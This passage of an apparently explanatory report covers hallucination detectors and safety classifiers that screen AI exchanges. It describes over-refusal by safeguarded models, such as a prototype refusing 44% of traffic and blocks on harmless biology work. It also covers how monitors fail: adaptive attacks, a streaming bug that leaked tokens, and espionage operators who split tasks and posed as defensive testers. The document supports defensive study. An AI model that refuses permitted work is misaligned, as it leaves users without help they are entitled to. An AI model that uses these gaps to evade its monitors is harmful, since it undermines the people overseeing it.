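Semantic entropy also depends more on the question than on the particular answer. In the first example, it is 0.90 whether the user received the majority answer or the single answer of 1930. SelfCheckGPT would give 1930 a worse score because none of the other nine answers supports it.

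Both methods multiply the computation needed for a response. Ten samples take about ten times as much as one, and a monitor may then have to compare up to 45 pairs of answers for meaning. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations, which avoids the sampling but is somewhat less accurate. Because the classifier learns to predict disagreement between answers, it may also miss a mistake that the model repeats every time.

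Long answers are even harder to check because two biographies of the same person, for example, almost never have exactly the same meaning. A monitor has to compare them piece by piece.

### Training a probe on labelled hallucinations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to detect invented details rather than infer them from disagreement. Their probes score each token as the model produces it, so a monitor can mark a false name before a long answer is complete.

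To collect hallucinations, the team used 2,280 fact-seeking prompts from the existing LongFact set and wrote about ten times as many new ones. The new prompts cover specialist topics, famous people and landmark court cases, or require citations. Each prompt also includes an instruction to provide as many specific details as possible, which gives the model many chances to make errors. Claude 4 Sonnet then labelled the details by web search, as described above.

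The labels apply to entities, such as people, organisations, places, dates and citations. Each entity is an exact span of the response, so every token in it can take the entity's label. SAFE rewrites claims, so they no longer line up with the original tokens.

The probe turns the activations **h**ᵢ at token *i* into a probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity:

*p*ᵢ = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + *b*).

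Training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*, and σ converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1, as in the last step of the toxicity classifiers described earlier. The activations come from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. In Llama-3.3-70B, each token has 8,192 activations at that layer, so the probe has 8,193 learned numbers and adds almost no computation to generation.

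Labels for whole entities cause a difficulty in training. If the model writes "born in 2002" and the right year is 2001, the entire span may carry the label "hallucinated", although only the end of the year is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two penalties:

*L* = (1 − ω) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ BCE(*y*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(*y*ₛ, max *p*ᵢ in *s*).

Here *y* is 1 for a hallucinated token or span and 0 for any other. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −ln *p* when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is 0, so a confident wrong score produces a large loss. The first sum covers every token. Its weight *w*ᵢ is ten times as large for tokens inside labelled entities as for the rest, which would otherwise dominate because they are so numerous. The second sum covers the entities *s*, using only the highest-scoring token in each.

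Suppose the date is wrong and the probe gives the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first penalty is 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 6.32, and nearly all of it comes from low scores on tokens that contain no error. The second penalty is 0.11, because one high score is enough to keep it low. If the date were correct, the same 0.9 would make the second penalty 2.30. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and then concentrates on the most informative ones.

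The team also tested a more powerful version with LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to the layers before the probe. The table gives AUCs, except in the last column, which gives the LoRA probe's recall when it flags 10% of the correct items.

| Test and model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Recall, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
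| LongFact, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 68% |
| HealthBench, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 91% |
| MATH, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. HealthBench contains medical questions that need long answers, and TriviaQA contains quiz questions with short answers. The probes were not trained on HealthBench or on the mathematics problems in MATH, so their results on those two sets are evidence that they learned something more general than the facts in their training data.

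Unlike a linear probe, adapters change the model's output. Obeso and colleagues therefore recommend adding a penalty during training for any change in the model's predictions. With this penalty, the 8-billion-parameter Llama kept an AUC of 0.89, and a judging model rated its answers better than the original model's 52.8% of the time, so there was no sign that the answers had become worse.

Liang and Wang tried to make the probe more powerful in a different way, by training a small neural network on the same kind of labels, using activations from Qwen2.5-7B. They report an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for a linear probe, but recall at a false positive rate of 10% rose only from 69% to 70%. Their table also gives the same figures for accuracy and AUC to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different measures, so the improvement needs confirmation.

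### What the probes still miss

Even with an AUC of 0.90, the LoRA probe could raise more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a long answer contains 100 names, dates and citations, ten of them false. With a recall of 72% and a false positive rate of 10%, the probe would flag about seven of the false details and nine of the true ones.

Noisy labels affect both the probes' training and these scores. When a probe disagrees with a search-based label, the label is sometimes wrong. These labels are used for both training and testing on long answers, so a probe can also score higher by learning the labeller's biases, such as a bias towards marking obscure names as hallucinated.

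The focus on entities leaves out other kinds of error. If a model reverses which of two companies sued the other, the claim is false but both names are real. The labelling model sometimes marked a longer phrase, such as a fabricated claim that someone was arrested "at his residence in San Diego", and the probes learned to detect some of these. But Obeso and colleagues did not set out to catch false relationships or contradictions of a supplied source.

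They also tried using the scores to stop a model before it finished a wrong answer, replacing the answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B without this monitor attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The monitor raised accuracy on the remaining answers, but a meaningful reduction in hallucinations meant losing about half of the correct answers. The team concluded that the probes weren't reliable enough for production.

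A probe can also detect hallucinations in another model's text if the probe's own model processes that text first. Across five open models, AUCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for a model's own output. Companies that rent a closed model and can't read its activations could therefore run its answers through an open model with a probe, though this would take extra computing. The probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model lacks the information needed to identify a larger one's correct answers, so performance could drop further on the output of today's leading models.

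### A study in which plain confidence did better

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, got much less favourable results for probes. They asked seven models the same 500 TriviaQA questions and trained linear probes to predict which answers were wrong. They compared the probes with the model's confidence, meaning the probability of its answer adjusted for length. The table gives the AUC for each.

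| Model | Parameters | Probe | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence won in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, even though Roy and colleagues reported the probe's best result from five positions in the answer. With 500 questions, the gaps of 0.02 to 0.04 could easily be chance, but those of 0.08 and 0.10 in the two largest models are harder to dismiss. (The study's abstract gives a gap of 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B, which doesn't match its table.)

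The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Obeso and colleagues also found that a simple measure of uncertainty beat a linear probe on TriviaQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, by 0.94 to 0.92. Most tokens in a short answer carry the fact in question, so low probability is a fairly direct sign of uncertainty about that fact. In a long answer, probabilities are also lowered by the many more choices of wording and of what to mention next. That would explain why token entropy scored only 0.74 on the same model's long answers, while the linear probe scored 0.85.

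Length can't be the whole explanation, because the linear probe did well on TriviaQA too. The amount of training data is another likely factor. Roy and colleagues trained each probe on about 400 questions, with one label per answer. Obeso and colleagues trained theirs on about 25,000 responses, many with dozens of labelled entities.

The probes also read different tokens. Obeso and colleagues took the highest score among the tokens that state the answer itself, such as the digits of a year. Roy and colleagues read one position at a time, from just before the first token of the response to the fourth token after it. If a model begins with "The answer is", those positions may come before the fact.

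Differences between models probably matter less. Most of the models Roy and colleagues tested are old and were not trained to follow instructions. But Liang and Wang's linear probe reached 0.90 on long answers from the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, while Roy and colleagues' probe reached 0.67 on a model of the same family and size. A direct test would train both kinds of probe on the same questions. Until someone does that, a team that needs to check short answers has good reason to start with token probabilities, which the model produces anyway.

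Probes do have one advantage over confidence. They can give a warning before the model writes anything, so an application could search for documents first. But in tests by Roy and colleagues, the AUC at that point never exceeded 0.66. In two models, the signal was stronger there than four tokens later, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.038. They state that the first result remains significant after a correction for running seven tests, but the correction they name would require a p-value below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and neither result meets that threshold.

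They also tested whether the probe's direction could correct wrong answers. They took the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers, then added multiples of it to the model's activations just before the answer began. They tried six strengths, three positive and three negative, on all seven models. None of the 42 combinations corrected any wrong answers.

Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany hallucination without causing it, or that changing one layer at one position may be too crude. A simpler possibility is that the model never learned the missing fact. A general signal for "likely to be wrong" can't supply the year a bridge opened. The best realistic outcome would then be an answer of "I don't know", which the test counted as a failure. Obeso and colleagues informally observed that some of their adapters made the model more likely to express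 uncertainty, which suggests that training on this signal could affect caution even if it can't supply missing facts.

### A monitor that works on unfamiliar models

A probe is specific to the model it was trained on, because the same position in another model's activations can represent something different. A team that changes models would usually have to collect labels and train a new probe. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to avoid this by reading attention.

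Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. For every token, a head assigns weights to the tokens before it, which determine how much information it takes from each. Lookback Lens, a method from 2024, uses these weights to detect hallucination. It compares the weight a head gives to the supplied document with the weight it gives to the words the model has already generated. In certain heads, a low share of the weight on the document suggests that the model is adding something the document doesn't contain.

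The useful heads are in different places in different models. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared their LookbackLens values head by head for the same hallucinated token and found a correlation of only 0.04. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged.

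LEMON is built so that its score doesn't depend on the order of the attention heads. It treats tokens as points in a network, linked by attention weights, and passes information along the links from earlier tokens to later ones. It also uses the probability of each generated token. On unfamiliar models, a version without the restriction on head order averaged an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.69 for the best full version.

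For the main test, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on five models and tested it on a sixth, rotating until they had tested it on all six. They used RAGTruth, a benchmark for faithfulness in which models summarise text, answer questions from documents and describe data. LEMON scored 0.69, compared with 0.60 for token probabilities. A probe on activations scored 0.51, close to guessing, when the team moved it from one model to another.

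They then ran the same trained monitors on ten further combinations of models and data, in which models answered questions from memory. LEMON averaged 0.68 and token probabilities 0.54, even though LEMON was trained to detect departures from a source and now had to detect false statements with no source. Each test used only about 50 to 100 examples, and token probabilities did better on one model, Phi-4-mini.

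The failure of the transferred activation probe doesn't contradict Obeso and colleagues' cross-model result. Obeso and colleagues kept their probe on the model it was trained on and had that model process text written by another model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied the probe to the new model's activations, which have a different layout.

LEMON raised the time per token by 6% to 8% on Llama-2-13B. Most of the added time was spent extracting the attention weights, which the fast software for computing attention doesn't normally store, and updating the network that links the tokens. The team timed only one example. The work per token grows with the length of the text, so LEMON would probably add more time per token in a long conversation.

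An AUC of 0.69 is too low for blocking answers automatically, but it may be enough for choosing which responses get a more intensive check while a team collects labels for a new model. All 16 models in the study have 13 billion parameters or fewer. The operator also needs access to the attention weights, so the method can't be used with most rented models.

### How often leading models guess

Detectors have less to catch if a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. Training can encourage guessing instead, as a later section explains. Artificial Analysis measures this guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. The current version has 3,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Models answer without search tools or supplied documents (Jackson, Keating and colleagues,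 *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

The firm's "hallucination rate" has an unusual denominator:

rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered partially or declined to answer, leaving out those it answered correctly.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, both at maximum reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, and Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, had the lowest rates, at 4% each.

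Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers must be wrong. The model therefore guessed wrong on about 57% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

A low hallucination rate can also mean that a model refuses too many questions, since one that refused every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, but with only 1.7 billion parameters it can store few facts, so it presumably declines many questions. A company choosing a model needs to know its accuracy as well as its hallucination rate.

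In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 59%, but that doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI's models have got worse, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

Developers' own figures can differ widely from Artificial Analysis's. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% later the same day. OpenAI described its changes to the post as fixes to give the best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis's figure for the same model was 51%. Two such figures can both be right if their denominators differ. A model that answers 96% of questions correctly, gets 2% wrong and declines the other 2% has an error rate of 2% across all questions, but 50% under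 Artificial Analysis's definition.

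## Screening every exchange for dangerous requests, 2023 to 2026

On a few subjects, mainly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one detailed answer could contribute to serious harm. Reviewing logs the next day is too late for these, so some developers check every exchange as it happens and stop the response if it looks dangerous. Because the check runs on every exchange, it has to use little compute and rarely be wrong.

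### Why developers added classifiers to refusal training

Developers first tried to prevent dangerous answers by training the model itself to refuse. This works for many plain requests, but by 2023 researchers had published jailbreaks that got round it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by its refusal training and found that it blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts on questions about chemical weapons. The test included only attempts that worked on a model without safety training, so the figure describes strong attacks, not ordinary harmful requests. The team also tried training a model on attacks that had succeeded, but the protection didn't reliably extend to new settings, such as code when the training attacks were in ordinary text.

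A separate classifier adds a second barrier, and the developer can update it without retraining the main model. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic designed theirs mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on nearly all questions in a field. A non-expert trying to make a weapon would need correct, detailed answers at many stages and couldn't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one.

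They illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose a step succeeds 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. If the safeguards let through a full answer for 60% of steps and a half-detailed answer for the rest, the average chance of success per step is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

For a process with ten steps, the chance of completing all of them falls from 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, to 0.77¹⁰, or 7%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake. A real user could ask follow-up questions, so the actual reduction may well be smaller.

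### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic had no large collection of labelled conversations about weapons, and people would have taken a long time to write one. It generated the examples instead:

1. Researchers write a "constitution", which lists the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. For chemical weapons, obtaining restricted chemicals is on the first list and explaining high-school chemistry is on the second.
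2. A version of Claude without safety training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software translates and rephrases these examples, and a model adds attempted jailbreaks.
4. Anthropic trains smaller or similar-sized Claude models on the results, together with a pool of ordinary harmless text.

Changing the policy requires retraining the classifier, as with OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier, but here nobody has to label the new examples by hand. Without the list of allowed content, the classifier refuses too many harmless requests that mention chemistry.

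The first system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. After each token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the whole response would be harmful, and the software stopped the response if the estimate crossed a threshold. In a test on 10,000 responses to jailbreaks, the system blocked 96.7%, but 117 responses (1.17%) had already revealed harmful information when it stopped them.

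### The first red-teaming programme

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Each participant tried to get answers to ten questions about dangerous weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. A language model graded the answers against a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, none of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the unguarded model's detail.

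However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusing that much traffic will stop many attacks, but few people would use the product.

The team then built a more practical version from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a much longer list of allowed content. It raised the share of jailbreak attempts that were blocked from 14% to 95%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more in the sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, and compute rose by 23.7%. The average conversation in Anthropic's cost estimate had about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens, so the classifiers used nearly all of this extra compute to process input.

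The 95% figure comes from automated attacks, because the human red-teamers had tested only the prototype. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

### Judging a response together with its request

In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described the successor. With two separate classifiers, attackers could make a request and its response each look harmless on its own. The first change was therefore to add an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then checks the response in batches of tokens as the model generates it, with the request still in view. The team found that its existing input classifier could do this without special training.

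To compare the designs, Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers eight questions and offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Some campaigns received far more attempts than others, so they reported vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

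Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate fell by more than half, from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand queries. But the counts are small, and if every query to either system had the same chance of success, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about a quarter of the time. The time attackers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Four attacks on the older system were universal at the half-detail standard and took 27 hours each on average, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

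The exchange classifier also used 50% more compute than the older pair, because a larger model now had to check the output.

### What a cascade costs

The second change was to put a cheaper classifier in front of the expensive one, as the first stage of a cascade. If the first stage costs a fraction *c* of what the second costs per exchange, and passes on a share *f* of the traffic, the average cost compared with running the second stage on everything is

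cost = *c* + *f*.

In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore cost 0.333 + 0.100 = 0.433, or about 43%, of what running the second classifier on all traffic would cost. The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of that total. Passing on only 5% of traffic would save just 5 percentage points, so a cheaper first stage offers much more room for savings.

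Cunningham and colleagues report that the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage model accounted for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself, somewhat below the 2.3 that the formula gives.

Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because passing an exchange on to the second doesn't interrupt the user. Misses must be rare because the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first flags. If the first stage flagged 98% of harmful exchanges and the second caught 95% of those, the cascade's recall would be 0.98 × 0.95, or 93%. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal tests. Red-teaming found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange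 classifier.

### A probe as the first stage

Probes on a model's activations, described earlier for hallucination, take so little computation that the first term of the formula is nearly zero. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, 21,000 times as many.

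Anthropic's probe gives each token a raw score, which is positive if the activations suggest harm and negative if they don't. One odd token can produce a high score by accident, so the probe averages the scores of the last 16 tokens:

*z*ₜ = (1/16) Σ (**w** · **a**ₛ + *b*), for *s* from *t* − 15 to *t*.

Here **a**ₛ is the activations at token *s* from all the model's layers, and training sets **w** and *b*. In operation, the system uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because that requires storing only one number. Averaging over too few or too many tokens made the probe worse, and 16 was about the best length.

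The training labels create a further problem. Each label covers a whole exchange, but two responses can begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns dangerous. If training penalised every token equally, the probe would learn to treat that shared paragraph as half suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the penalty at each position by

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ).

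If a harmful response has just two positions, with an average score of −3 in the harmless opening and +3 in the dangerous part, the opening gets only 0.25% of the weight. The probe therefore receives almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless response with the same scores, the mistaken +3 would get 99.75% of the weight and a large penalty. This suits how the monitor works in practice, since a single confident false alarm is enough to stop a good answer.

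The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. When the probe used all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. This rate was close to that of a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and lower than that of the smaller classifier previously used as the first stage. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

### The final system

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of them. A classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 then reads the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

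*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier.

For example, if the probe gives 2.0 and the classifier gives −1.0, the combined score is 0.65. Keeping the probe's score in the decision helps because the two make different mistakes. Their scores on attacks were less closely correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, and the combination let through fewer attacks than either one alone.

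The probe uses almost no compute, so the formula gives compute use of about 0.055, compared with 0.433 for the earlier cascade. That is a 7.9-fold reduction, close to the roughly eightfold one Cunningham and colleagues report. Their full comparison is below.

| System | Compute (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
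| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and 29 times less than the older design. Anthropic estimates that using it to guard Claude Opus 4 would add roughly 1% to compute, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

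The drop in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% fall, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like fall is about a third. Both designs in the middle of the table refused slightly less than the final one. These systems guarded different Claude models, whose users may have asked different things.

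The 0.05% flag rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and includes both correct and false flags. If only 100 exchanges in a million were harmful, as in the example at the start, at least 400 of the 500 flags in that million would be false.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. This rate of discovery is the lowest of the four, but it rests on a single success. Under the assumption of equal chances used above, luck alone would produce a result this good relative to the older design about one time in seven. The evidence that the new system needs less compute is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust.

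### Short attacks in long inputs

Google DeepMind also uses probes to screen requests to its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the simplest design, which scores every token and averages the scores over the whole prompt, fails on long inputs.

Suppose a harmful request is 50 tokens long, each with a score of +5, and harmless tokens score −1. By itself, the request averages +5. If a user places it in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average becomes

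(50 × 5 − 99,950 × 1) / 100,000 ≈ −1.0,

which is practically the same as for harmless text. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, reduces this dilution but doesn't remove it, because thousands of harmless tokens with small weights can still outweigh 50 harmful ones.

Taking the highest score instead solves the problem, since the maximum in this example is +5 at any length. MultiMax, a version by Kramár and colleagues, learns several ways of scoring a token, takes the maximum for each and adds up the maximums. But every extra token is another chance of a false alarm, as with the toxicity monitors that check a response during generation.

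The team chose a compromise that averages scores over each run of ten neighbouring tokens, using learned weights, and takes the highest average. With equal weights, one stray +5 among nine scores of −1 gives an average of only −0.4, while ten harmful tokens in a row, each scoring +5, still average +5. Anthropic's monitor works in much the same way, because it acts as soon as its running average crosses the threshold.

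The long prompts in Google's test contained harmless code, some with an attack inserted. Those without an attack averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The "adapted" attacks in the table are ones a language model reworked to get past safeguards. The overall error is a weighted average across nine test sets, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Detector | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, long attacks | Missed, adapted attacks | Overall error |
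| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest ten-token average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

All these probes except the attention probe in the fifth row were trained only on short prompts. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. A better way of combining scores gave nearly the same result without long prompts in the training data.

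The team also searched for new designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. After about 2,500 attempts, it had arrived at versions of MultiMax on its own. Its best probe had an overall error of 2.53%, too close to the selected design's error for the test to show which was better.

### Letting the probe decide when to ask a language model

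Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, but with two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Only prompts in between go to a language model, which makes the final decision. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, a high probe score always leads to a second check.

A cascade that used the probe for most prompts and sent about 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than either detector alone. The probe is weaker than Flash, but the two make different mistakes, and the probe is most reliable when its score is extreme. The cascade therefore uses the probe's result for prompts with extreme scores and Flash's for the rest. One version outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

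The saving is well established, but the gain in accuracy is not. The margins of error for most settings overlap, and the researchers identified the best settings from the test results. They also state that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but their table shows a higher error for that probe (2.50%) than for Flash (2.04%).

The main experiments cover only cyber misuse, and the probes read only inputs. These experiments therefore can't show whether a probe would catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question, or how well the designs would work for detecting biological misuse. Google has nevertheless put probes based on this work into its Gemini products.

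### Attackers who adapt

Google's selected probe missed 42% of the adapted attacks, and even Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adjust to the defence. Anthropic's results look better but depend on who is attacking. No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade with substantial effort and automated tools.

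After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for more than two weeks. The company argues that the bypass exposed no unusual ability, because all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration.

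Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Some failures don't require a clever attacker, because the fault is in the software around the classifier. In the first red-teaming programme, one report seemed to show a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the responses, but a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens before the response stopped.

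A classifier also protects only the traffic it runs on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A low refusal rate or high recall on other traffic is not evidence about exchanges like these, so a team needs to check which traffic its classifier screens as well as how accurate it is.

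### Legitimate work that resembles misuse

Security and biology professionals often need the same help as an attacker. A company may hire testers to break into its own network, and scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. In its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic divides requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment at launch |
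| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by attacking it | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow |

A classifier can't determine from the text of a request in the high-risk group who is asking or with whose permission, as with the fraud email described at the start. Better training can help it recognise ordinary debugging, but can't supply information that the text lacks.

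Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic sets a "safety margin" by blocking some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It set a larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and at first blocked almost all biology requests. When a classifier fires, a less capable Claude model answers the request instead. At launch, Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. That ceiling is far above the 0.05% in the January study, although a session can contain many exchanges and the new rules cover many more subjects.

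The interventions annoyed customers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. This cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't.

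Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that cyber interventions per session fell by about 60% with Fable 5.1 in September. Part of the fall came from a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. Flagging such searches used to be correct but now counts as a false alarm, so the fall doesn't measure the classifier's improvement alone. The safeguards still redirect penetration testing and requests to write exploits, and they remain more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Opus 5, according to Anthropic's safety documentation for the model.

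Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, to professionals who need the blocked abilities, through programmes that vet applicants. The vetting provides information that the text of a request lacks. As of September, only a set of US organisations could use the model, so most security testers and biologists still had to work with a weaker model.

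## Finding malicious operations across many exchanges, 2024 to 2026

A classifier that screens single exchanges has no good reason to block requests to compare suppliers, translate a letter or fill in a tender form, because office workers make them every day. A buyer for a weapons maker might make the same requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to obtain goods, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Each request looked mundane, but the manager also used the account to write briefings that openly described how to get round European export controls.

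Some operators deliberately split up their work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who gave Claude small tasks that looked innocent, without the context that would have revealed their purpose. The attackers also told Claude that the work was defensive testing for a security firm.

### Signals across an account or a group of accounts

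Reading many exchanges together can reveal the order and volume of requests, the infrastructure behind them and any recurring aim. Each of these signals can also have an innocent explanation. The examples below come from the September 2026 report.

| Signal | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence | Tender forms, then letters that hide the final buyer, then a briefing on avoiding export controls | A compliance officer studying how evasion works |
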